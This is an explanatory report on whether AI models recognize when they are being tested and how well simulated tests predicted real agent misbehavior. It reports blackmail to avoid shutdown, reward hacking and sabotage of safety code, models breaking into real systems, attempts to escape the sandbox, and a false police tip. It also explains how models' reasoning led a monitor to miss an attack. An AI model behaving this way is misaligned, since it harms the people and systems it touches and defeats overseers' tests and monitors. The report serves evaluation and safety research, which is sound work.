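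Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier studies checked.

### What models say and what they represent

A model that can recognize a test might never consider whether it is being tested while it works. Unprompted recognition is easiest to look for in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet discussing evaluations in up to a third of its runs in one set of tests. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which stated recognition rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

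Written remarks give only a lower limit, because a model can register something without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the two in six openly available models. They used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer of the network, they averaged the difference in internal activity:

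*v* = (1/16) × the sum over all pairs of [*a*(real user) − *a*(evaluator)]

Here *a* is the list of numbers describing the layer's activity at the end of a prompt, so *v* is a direction in the space of possible activity. The researchers scored each new prompt by how far its activity lay along *v*, then checked whether the scores separated real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

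In every model, the best layer separated the two with a score above 0.7, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1. But in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to the benchmark questions, an AI judge found no sign that the model had recognized a test. The internal scores also didn't predict which answers would contain such a sign. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

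These results show that searching for remarks that voice suspicion can miss a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that the models were privately treating the questions as tests. Real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in subject and style, so a direction could separate them without representing anything about testing. Choosing the best of many layers also inflates the score. Still, the direction had some connection with what the models wrote, since remarks about being tested became more common when Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal activity of four models toward the evaluator end.

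For two of the models, the researchers could also examine earlier stages of training. The separation existed before the models were trained as assistants and grew when that training began. Internet text contains plenty of exam questions and benchmark problems, and a network that predicts text well will learn to tell them from ordinary conversation. As with Ofria's organisms, we need not suppose that a model set out to detect its testers.

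Anthropic uses another tool, which translates a model's internal activity into sentences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the example of a long simulated conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly suggesting friends, family and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise at several points.

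These translations are sometimes wrong about details, and researchers have no independent record of what a model represents to check them against. Anthropic also used the tool mostly on transcripts its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and on an early version of the model. The examples therefore show that silent recognition can occur, but not how often it does.

### Does recognition change conduct?

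The 43 percent figure for Mythos 5.2 comes from an AI judge's reading of each transcript. A transcript counts only if the internal readings connect recognition of the test to a choice, which suggests that recognition changed the model's conduct. But nobody ran the same scenario with recognition removed to see whether the model would have chosen differently. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behavior changes, or whether it changes for better or worse.

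To show that recognizing a test changes how an agent acts, researchers have to vary recognition while holding everything else constant. They have tried to do this by editing the model's written reasoning, changing the prompt, and altering the model's internal activity.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Across 26 evaluations, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, so it might have behaved better partly because it recognized the tests. To check, the researchers removed or added such remarks and had the model continue from the edited reasoning. It took covert actions more often when the remarks were removed and less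 often when they were added.

Deleting or inserting a model's remarks about being tested gives better evidence than a simple correlation, because a contrived scenario might cause both the remarks and the good behavior. But deleting a remark doesn't remove whatever led the model to write it. The model may still recognize the test without saying so, in which case the experiment would understate the effect. Inserted remarks may overstate it by pushing a model toward a conclusion it would not have reached itself.

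**Changing the prompt.** peralice's added sentence cut Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut by 27 percentage points, but it cut the previous version's, Fable 5.1's, only from 57 to 53 percent. Most earlier models had also kept cheating when told about the test, like the models in the supervisor gridworld. The change between the two versions is therefore notable, though tentative, as peralice says, because it comes from a few days' work on a single environment.

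Besides revealing a test, the sentence told the model that the benchmark measured its *behavior*, which the model may have taken as a hint to follow the rules. A fairer comparison would also include one sentence that mentioned observation without a test and another that mentioned a test of something else, such as speed. Attempts to make a scenario more realistic have the same problem. If testers add details and the model behaves worse, they still have to find out whether the realism or one of the details caused the change.

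Two of peralice's other observations support the idea that Fable 5.2 behaves better in tests that look like traps. In environments built to tempt models into cheating, it cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on a public coding task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and it also seemed to exaggerate its results and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5 did. A tester who used only the traps would have ranked it as far more honest than Opus 5.5.

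Researchers can test whether recognizing an evaluation changes a model's behavior by altering the model's internal activity. Anthropic has reported experiments of this kind in system cards since Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late 2025. According to Tim Hua, who works on the same technique, researchers first find internal directions associated with testing, either by comparing pairs of prompts (for example, one that calls the scenario fiction and one that calls it real) or by locating individual features that become active in evaluations. They then rerun the test while suppressing those directions. If recognizing the test had been reducing misbehavior, the model should now misbehave more.

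Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when some of the model's internal features were suppressed, remarks about testing became much less common and misaligned behavior increased in some cases. One of these features represented "fake or suspicious content" and had been active when the model read a set of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

The Sonnet 4.5 result is hard to interpret, because suppressing that feature could make a model less suspicious in general. A person who stopped noticing anything odd about an offer of illegal money might accept it more often, without wondering whether the offer was a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives direct evidence of such side effects. Its experiments applied four methods from Claude system cards to the open model Kimi-K2.5. Only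 the method that compares fiction with reality changed recognition, and it also changed harmfulness. A new method could raise or lower recognition, but harmful behavior fell in both cases. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that models behave worse whenever they stop recognizing tests.

Results also vary from model to model. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), changing models' recognition of a test made some comply more readily with harmful requests and others less. Large changes to internal activity can also damage a model. At some settings, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues altered returned empty answers.

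Researchers can check the technique on a model whose response to tests they already know. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a harmless kind of annotation to its code during evaluations but not in deployment. When they suppressed the model's recognition of an evaluation, it wrote code as it would have in deployment. So the technique can reveal hidden differences in behavior. But the researchers deliberately built this difference into the model, and a difference that arises during ordinary training may not depend on a single direction that testers can find.

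Together, these experiments make it likely that recognizing a test changes how some language models behave in some tests, but they don't show how large the effect is in general. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that recognition had so far had only modest effects on behavior. The later results for Fable 5.2 don't contradict that judgment, because they come from a newer model and a different method, but they are a reason not to assume it still holds.

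### When recognition makes conduct worse

Some agents behave worse when they recognize a test, although most worries about test recognition concern agents that behave too well. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) described a test of how well the model could find obscure information on the web. In some runs, the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Recognizing the test let it cheat in a way that would not be possible with an ordinary research request.

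A model may also misbehave because it concludes that nothing is at stake. In some cases, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1's internal activity indicated that it considered the environment fake and saw an opening for an unauthorized action, which it then took. In other cases, it recognized a test without mentioning it and behaved well. Recognition can therefore bias results on the same test in either direction, even for the same model.

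Bad behavior in a recognized test still matters, because a model that causes harm whenever it believes a setting is fake will also cause harm in a real setting that it mistakes for a fake one. Anthropic now measures how often its models take seriously harmful actions after deciding that their situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 took such actions much less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. This suggests that training can improve how models behave after they recognize a test without making them less likely to recognize one.

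### Robots, vehicles and weapons

All of these experiments used language models. There appears to be no comparable published evidence on whether learned controllers in robots, vehicles or weapons recognize tests. Nobody seems to have looked for a difference in such a controller's internal activity between simulation and reality, suppressed that difference, and measured what the controller then did.

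Tests can contain cues that would let an agent recognize them. For example, the X-62A's agents could have used the opponent's data link to tell mock dogfights from combat. There is no evidence that they did, and their training is not known to have rewarded it.

A controller's behavior can also depend on such cues even if it doesn't recognize the test in any meaningful sense. The model car's camera network failed on the hard track only with simulated images, probably because it had learned to steer by details that the simulator rendered poorly. The simulator made this car look worse than it was, but the same kind of dependence could make another car look better than it is.

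A real problem would most plausibly arise the way Ofria's did. Suppose the Navy tests each version of its landing controller on the same 500 simulated approaches and retrains any that fail. Over many rounds, this favors versions that land gently on those approaches, whatever they do elsewhere. If the simulated deck has a texture that no real deck has, a version that lands gently only above that texture will pass as easily as one that always lands gently.

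Testers can check for test-dependent behavior more easily in a controller than in a language model. They can take a recorded approach to a real ship, replace only the deck's texture with the simulated one, and see whether the controller's commands change. They should also try a third texture that appears in neither setting, because a controller that reacts to any unfamiliar surface has a different fault. The check covers only the cues that testers think to replace.

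### How much a clean result is worth

Some evaluators have concluded that a test that finds no misbehavior can be nearly worthless if the model recognizes it as a test. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its recognizing the tests (Fortune, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention a more recent case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had shown clear signs of recognizing all three basic scenarios, and Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

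Evaluators can discard a test when the model's output mentions being tested. Recognition that goes unmentioned is harder to deal with, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

Others reply that recognition is one source of error among many and that testers can measure it. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, notes that the model also improved in parts of the evaluation where it had too little context to know it was being tested. This is a good argument that recognition doesn't explain the whole improvement, though it depends on the testers' judgment of what the model could know. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a recognition score beside each safety result, so that readers can give less weight to tests that models easily identify.

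Simple arithmetic shows how far testers can account for an agent recognizing a test. Suppose an agent misbehaves on one run in 1,000 when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does.

| Share of test runs the agent recognizes | Rate of misbehavior in testing | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
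| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

If an agent recognizes 80 percent of test runs, testers can compensate by running five times as many. At 99 percent, they need a hundred times as many. The table's figures also depend on the agent recognizing each run independently. If it always recognizes a certain kind of scenario, more runs of that scenario reveal nothing. The Haiku 4.5 tests had this problem because they consisted of many variants of three stories. Writing new kinds of scenarios would therefore help testers more than adding variants of old ones.

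Developers can also try to make models less likely to recognize tests, by removing obvious cues or building tests from records of real usage. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes filtering descriptions of particular tests and oversight methods out of training text, but says the case for this still rests heavily on intuition. Filtering could stop a model from recognizing a published benchmark by name, but the model could still notice that a scenario is contrived.

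Recognizing a test is most likely to distort the results when testers are looking for deception, sabotage or rule-breaking, because training has usually taught the model that testers disapprove of these. This is less of a problem when nothing in training marked the behavior as unwanted. For example, the Navy's retrained controller would drop the drone from two meters in a test as readily as at sea, because its reward scored the drop as a good landing.

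## What simulated tests of language-model agents predicted about real use

Testers can learn how well a simulated test predicts behavior in real use by comparing its results with what the same agents later do. Psychologists who design aptitude tests call this property predictive validity. A simulated workplace, codebase or market can elicit misbehavior that would not occur in real use or fail to reveal misbehavior that would. A test that every model failed would miss no misbehaving model, but it would not help a developer decide which model to release.

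Until 2026, researchers had little real misbehavior to compare with the tests. That year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed cases in which their models had acted on real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's accounts are detailed enough to compare with its earlier tests, so most of the evidence in this section comes from its models. This doesn't mean that they behave worse than other companies' models.

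### Blackmail in a simulated company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, June 2025) describes the best-known simulated workplace. A model handled a fictional company's email and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the inbox that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Its instructions did not mention blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

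The study tested 16 models, including in other scenarios where they had an incentive to leak documents to a competitor or let the executive die. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models just dealt with the email. Explicit instructions not to use employees' personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

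Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. Lynch and colleagues conceded much of this, acknowledging that they had closed off milder options and placed the affair and the shutdown plan close together in a short inbox, where a model could hardly miss the connection. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised the same doubt about a later Anthropic scenario, in which Claude kept raising a safety concern after a simulated version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The lead researcher replied that the findings still showed serious gaps in control and accountability.

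The objection has more force against the rate than against the behavior. How often blackmail occurs in use depends on two factors:

*P*(blackmail) = *P*(such a situation arises) × *P*(blackmail, given such a situation)

A test in a simulated company estimates only how often an agent resorts to blackmail once it is in a situation like the simulated one. If an agent meets such a situation once in ten million sessions, a 96 percent rate in the simulator means about one case of blackmail in ten million sessions.

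Lynch and colleagues knew of no such case in real use. Developers have since trained models not to blackmail, so a continued absence of cases would be hard to interpret. The test may have exaggerated the danger, or it may have led to the training that prevented it. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic blames the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has completely removed the behavior from newer models.

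### When reward hacking spreads

A second Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), made a prediction that is easier to check. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks will misbehave elsewhere. They gave a model documents describing several cheats, then trained it on coding tasks with loopholes, taken from Claude's own training. One cheat made the test program exit with a success code before any tests ran.

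As the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in tests for unrelated misconduct. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that it hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety tools, though the researchers had not trained it to do any of these things. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12 percent of runs.

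The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chats. Afterward it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in tests that gave it tools and a task. A developer who relied on conversational tests would have missed the problem. The researchers had chosen tasks with loopholes and had taught the model about cheats in advance, so the study shows that the spread can happen but doesn't measure how often it happens in normal training.

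Later work supports the link. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the attack. A model could finish its task only by stealing administrator credentials, uploading a malicious dataset and using a leaked token to read private data. Eight ordinary Claude models never did this, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs.

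To study what such training teaches, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one training run that included no safety training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, July 2026). They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later the version, the more it favored what the grader rewarded. An ordinary graded test can't reveal this preference, because a model aiming to please the grader and one aiming to help the user will give the same answers wherever the grader rewards what the user wants.

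### Forecasting when hacking takes over

Before starting an expensive training run, developers would like to know whether it will teach the model to cheat. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) simulates the training run to forecast the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks.

The models trained on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. In one set, the prompt described a function called run_tests() that would check the solution, but the model could write that function itself and make it accept anything. In the other, the model could see example tests and hard-code the answers. For example, one solution to a grid-coloring problem returned a hard-coded 580,986 for a five-by-five grid.

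A model that hacks more at the start of training doesn't necessarily reach onset sooner, so SimHack tracks how behavior changes. For each problem, it stores the probability that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws simulated attempts, then adjusts these probabilities using multipliers and added amounts learned from earlier training runs. Suppose a problem starts at 10 percent correct, 2 percent hacks and 88 percent other. If the update multiplies the correct share by 1.2, triples the hacks and adds one percentage point to them, the new weights are 12, 7 and 88. Dividing 7 by the total of 107 gives a hacking rate of 6.5 percent. An update on one problem can also raise the hacking rate on others, so a rare hack can spread.

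The researchers fitted SimHack to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the results of eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. They compared its forecasts with the alternative of actually running each recipe five times.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |

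If hacking takes over at step 200, an 11.3 percent error is about 23 steps. The median of five real runs is a less accurate estimate because the onset varies a lot from run to run.

Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose four orders for presenting the problems, then trained models using those orders. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later than with four baseline orders. This was a successful prediction, because the forecast came before the training runs. But the simulator only predicts when a known, detectable kind of hacking will become dominant on problems it has already seen in other runs, so it can't predict a new kind of hacking.

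### How many loopholes there are

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often the tests in such environments accept wrong answers. The figures here come from a November revision of the audit, which was first released in June 2026. An AI attacker tried to write patches for 49 real software bugs that would pass the tests without fixing the bugs. Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the correct fix and counted it as an exploit only if the two behaved differently. One exploit checked which functions had called it and skipped the fix only inside two of the tests.

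With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4 percent of the tasks accepted an exploit. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8 percent. The rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, so a developer who audits an environment with today's model may underestimate how many tasks the next model can exploit.

The audit also looked at patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open coding agent. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the correct fix, 19.4 percent also behaved differently from it on a case described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. An AI reviewer judged 6.9 percent of the 873 to be wrong fixes. Comparing its verdicts with a second reviewer's gave a range of 6.4 to 10.5 percent, but no person checked the verdicts.

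An attacker that set out to cheat could do so on more than half of the tasks, while an agent trying to pass its tests produced a wrong fix about 7 percent of the time. The tasks were different, so the two rates can't be compared precisely. They would likely differ even on the same tasks, because the attacker's success rate measures how many opportunities to cheat exist, not how often an agent takes them.

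Rajan found that repairs were even less reliable than detection. Of the new tests that an AI wrote to close the loopholes, 61.9 percent rejected the correct fix. An AI judge's verdicts that a new test blocked an exploit were wrong in 30 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. Only one of the seven tasks it classified as repaired had been repaired. Discarding every test that rejected the correct fix lowered the judge's error rate, but 16 of the remaining 42 verdicts were still wrong.

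### Attacks that no test had predicted

The most serious failures of prediction came to light in July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but the outside partner that built the exercises had misconfigured them, so the models did have access.

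In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, registered an account on PyPI and published a malicious package there. PyPI is the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records.

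Anthropic's September assessment identifies two problems: recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged more possible harm but usually went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

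Pre-release tests had revealed milder forms of both problems. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 produced reasons to fix prices and then did so, though it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer's running processes for user credentials. Simulation had therefore predicted the kind of behavior, but Anthropic says its audits gave no warning of anything this severe. Nobody had tested the models on a security exercise that had no legitimate solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real.

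Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with extra tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests. This might have served as a warning, but the difference was within normal variation between training runs, and Anthropic released that version because employees found it more useful. Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a model trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

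### Rebuilding the incidents as tests

After the incidents, Anthropic's researchers built simulations of them and tested eight models. The table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package, in a capture-the-flag exercise, and how often it tried to escape its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Severe harm in the exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
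|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was the worst model in the exercise, as it had been in real use. But the rank correlation between the two columns is zero. The clearest mismatch is Mythos 5.1, which had the third-highest rate of severe harm but never attempted to escape. Some of this is noise, and the scenarios differ in more than their setting. Still, if one simulated test of recklessness can't predict the result of another, developers should be cautious about using either to predict how models will behave in real use.

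Mythos 5's simulated results can be roughly compared with its behavior in a real test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave it a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, as was the institute's normal practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. This is about a quarter of the simulated rate of 82 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent.

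The simulated rate was probably higher for several reasons. An automated auditor ran the simulation and tried to bring out bad behavior. The two tests also counted different things. In every simulated run with severe harm, the model had correctly written that something about the setting was fake. Anthropic adds that it doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task, arise in deployment. The blackmail study lacked the same information.

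The gap between tests and monitoring can be far larger. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model card for Mythos Preview, reports destructive actions in 18 to 25 percent of test runs that began partway through a prewritten transcript. In the company's monitoring of the model's work, fewer than one response in 10,000 involved getting around a restriction. These figures can't be used to check each other because they describe different behaviors and count different units, but the test figure would still be a very poor forecast for everyday use.

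### Replaying real usage

Testers who take situations from real usage don't have to guess how often each one arises. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes this method. Researchers take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, delete the final reply and have a newer model write its own. They then check the new replies for misbehavior. Ordinary situations appear in the sample about as often as they do in use, so the share of bad replies directly estimates the rate after release, provided that people ask the new model for similar things.

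The method can also reveal behavior that nobody designed a test for, given a large enough sample of ordinary requests. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web, because a flaw in training had rewarded superficial use of the tool. This behavior, called calculator hacking, made up most of the model's deceptive behavior in real use.

Replayed conversations are much weaker evidence about rare harm. By the 3/*n* rule, bounding the rate of harm at one in a million replies takes 3 million replies with no harm in them. The new model also can't act on the accounts and websites from the old conversation, so testers have to simulate whatever its tools return. And the old conversations don't include the new jobs that people give a more capable model.

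Anthropic replayed its incidents in a similar way, restarting several models just before the harmful steps. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Opus 5 in all of them. This apparent progress did not extend to every incident, since Opus 5 almost never held back on the transcript of another one, which involved an internal research model.

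The research model had stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. When the researchers restarted it from that same point, it stopped only about 5.5 percent of the time, so the original stop was mostly luck, which one real run could not have revealed. These replays covered few steps, whereas the original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Most of the models were also continuing a course of action that another model had begun, and a model might continue a course of action it would never have started, or start one it would not continue.

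### Tests on the live internet

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed smaller cases from its tests and its employees' use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and using link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the forms were on US government agencies' websites. The company says the cases had minimal impact.

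In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page about an unsolved murder had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

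The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic told the police about it in early October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

Testing on a copy of the website on a closed network would have prevented the harm, but it might also have hidden the misbehavior. The model would have filled in a form and completed its example task, and an automatic check would probably have recorded a success. The tip mattered because real detectives might read it, so testers would have recognized the failure in a simulation only if they considered who would receive the tip on the real website.

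The other cases involved flaws that no one building a simulator would have thought to include. When Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool it needed on a university's website, it found a script on the server that would return any file. It used the script to read the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. During an employee's statistics project, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee.

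Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Outside testers had also seen persistence in simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Aikido ran Claude Opus 4.6 against a simulated gym's booking system, and in nine of ten runs the agent got around a limit on how early members could book. A developer who knew this could have predicted that such agents would sometimes get around a real website's restrictions, but a false murder tip would have been much harder to predict.

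Live internet access therefore makes a test more realistic by turning it into real use, which testers may not be supervising. The agent encounters real flaws and real people who have not been asked to take part. Written instructions were poor protection. The capture-the-flag models were told that there was no internet access, and Haiku 4.5 was told not to do several harmful things, but the list did not include the harmful thing it did.

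Such cases are also hard to find afterward. Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a January break-in because the company had overlooked a set of runs with internet access. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins, but the smaller cases were found only later. One of the company's automatic monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI attack, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

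The company has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also built tools that blocked all the October cases in tests, but these were weak tests because the researchers already knew those cases when they built the tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate system that stops a run when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. This would help with mistakes like the misconfigured exercises, even if no one had predicted what the model would do next.

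### Teams of agents

In each of Anthropic's four break-ins, one copy of Claude worked alone. Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and testing each member separately can mislead testers about how the team behaves. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues used simulated software and consulting tasks to study why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams checked for problems less often, and when they came across one, they more often ignored it or passed it on.

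Predicting a team's behavior from tests of individual agents could produce large errors, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent working alone checks a program for a security hole 90 percent of the time. If five such agents checked independently, all five would skip the check in only one of every 100,000 programs. But if each agent, still acting independently, checks only 30 percent of the time when it has teammates, all five will skip the check in 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, of programs. That is more often than one agent working alone, and about 17,000 times as often as predicted from the individual tests.

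Srinivasan and colleagues found that it helped to name one agent as safety lead or to have a coordinator publish a safety specification. More communication, through group chats and mutual criticism, did not reliably help. A test result for a team therefore depends on how its members divide the work, and a company that reorganizes its agents may need to test them again even if the agents themselves have not changed.

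Agents can also pass misbehavior to each other. In Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model could come across a message board where other agents had left instructions for carrying out the attack. None of the eight ordinary models followed the instructions, but a test without the board could not have shown whether they would. Anthropic had not adequately covered settings with several agents before the summer's incidents and is now adding them.

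### Predicted and unpredicted misbehavior

The table compares what testers saw in simulation beforehand with what then happened.

| Misbehavior | In simulation beforehand | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail to avoid replacement | Up to 96% of runs in 2025 | No case known to the researchers in 2025, and developers then trained against it |
| Reward hacking taking over a training run | Onset forecast with an average error of 11.3% | Confirmed in later training runs, for known loopholes |
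| Getting around restrictions | Milder cases before release | Real servers and paid databases in 2026 |
| Attacking outside systems during an exercise | No test with the right conditions | Four incidents, and 9 of 43 runs in the UK |
| Sending the police a false tip | No published test resembled it | Discovered after 72 days |

Simulated tests successfully predicted tendencies that appear in many settings. A model that cheats on coding tasks or won't accept an obstacle will do so in a simulated gym as well as on a government website, so testers don't need to guess the exact circumstances. The tests missed behavior that arose from particular combinations: an impossible task with an open connection, or a harmless exercise on a page with a police form. After the incidents, researchers could easily reproduce some of them in simulation, which suggests that the simulators could have revealed them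 beforehand but nobody knew which situations to simulate.

The real incidents also differed in motive from the scenario that had attracted the most attention. Lynch and colleagues had warned of models that harm people to protect themselves or their own goals. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight and no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task, which the models pursued so hard that they did serious damage.

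## What an accreditation standard for learned agents would require

The Pentagon's general rules for accrediting simulators apply to every weapon, but its manual on operational testing of AI leaves out most learned agents. The manual, issued in December 2024, focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until testers have mature procedures for them. It appears not to have been revised as of late 2026.

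Some of the manual's rules would be worth extending to learned agents. Testers must characterize emergent behavior and reserve test data that developers never see. Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. But DoD framed many of these rules around datasets. Datasets suit a model that labels images, because its answer to one image doesn't affect which image comes next. A drone's actions determine what it sees next, so a fixed set of recorded images can't show where it would have flown.

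### Other military rules and civil ones

Two Pentagon guidebooks are broader but only advisory. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), on developmental testing, lists emergent behavior among the things to test early, before fixing it requires costly rework. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers autonomous physical systems, including those that rely on machine learning. It recommends extensive simulation, adversarial testing, runtime assurance and task-by-task certification. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how black-box components will perform in untested scenarios.

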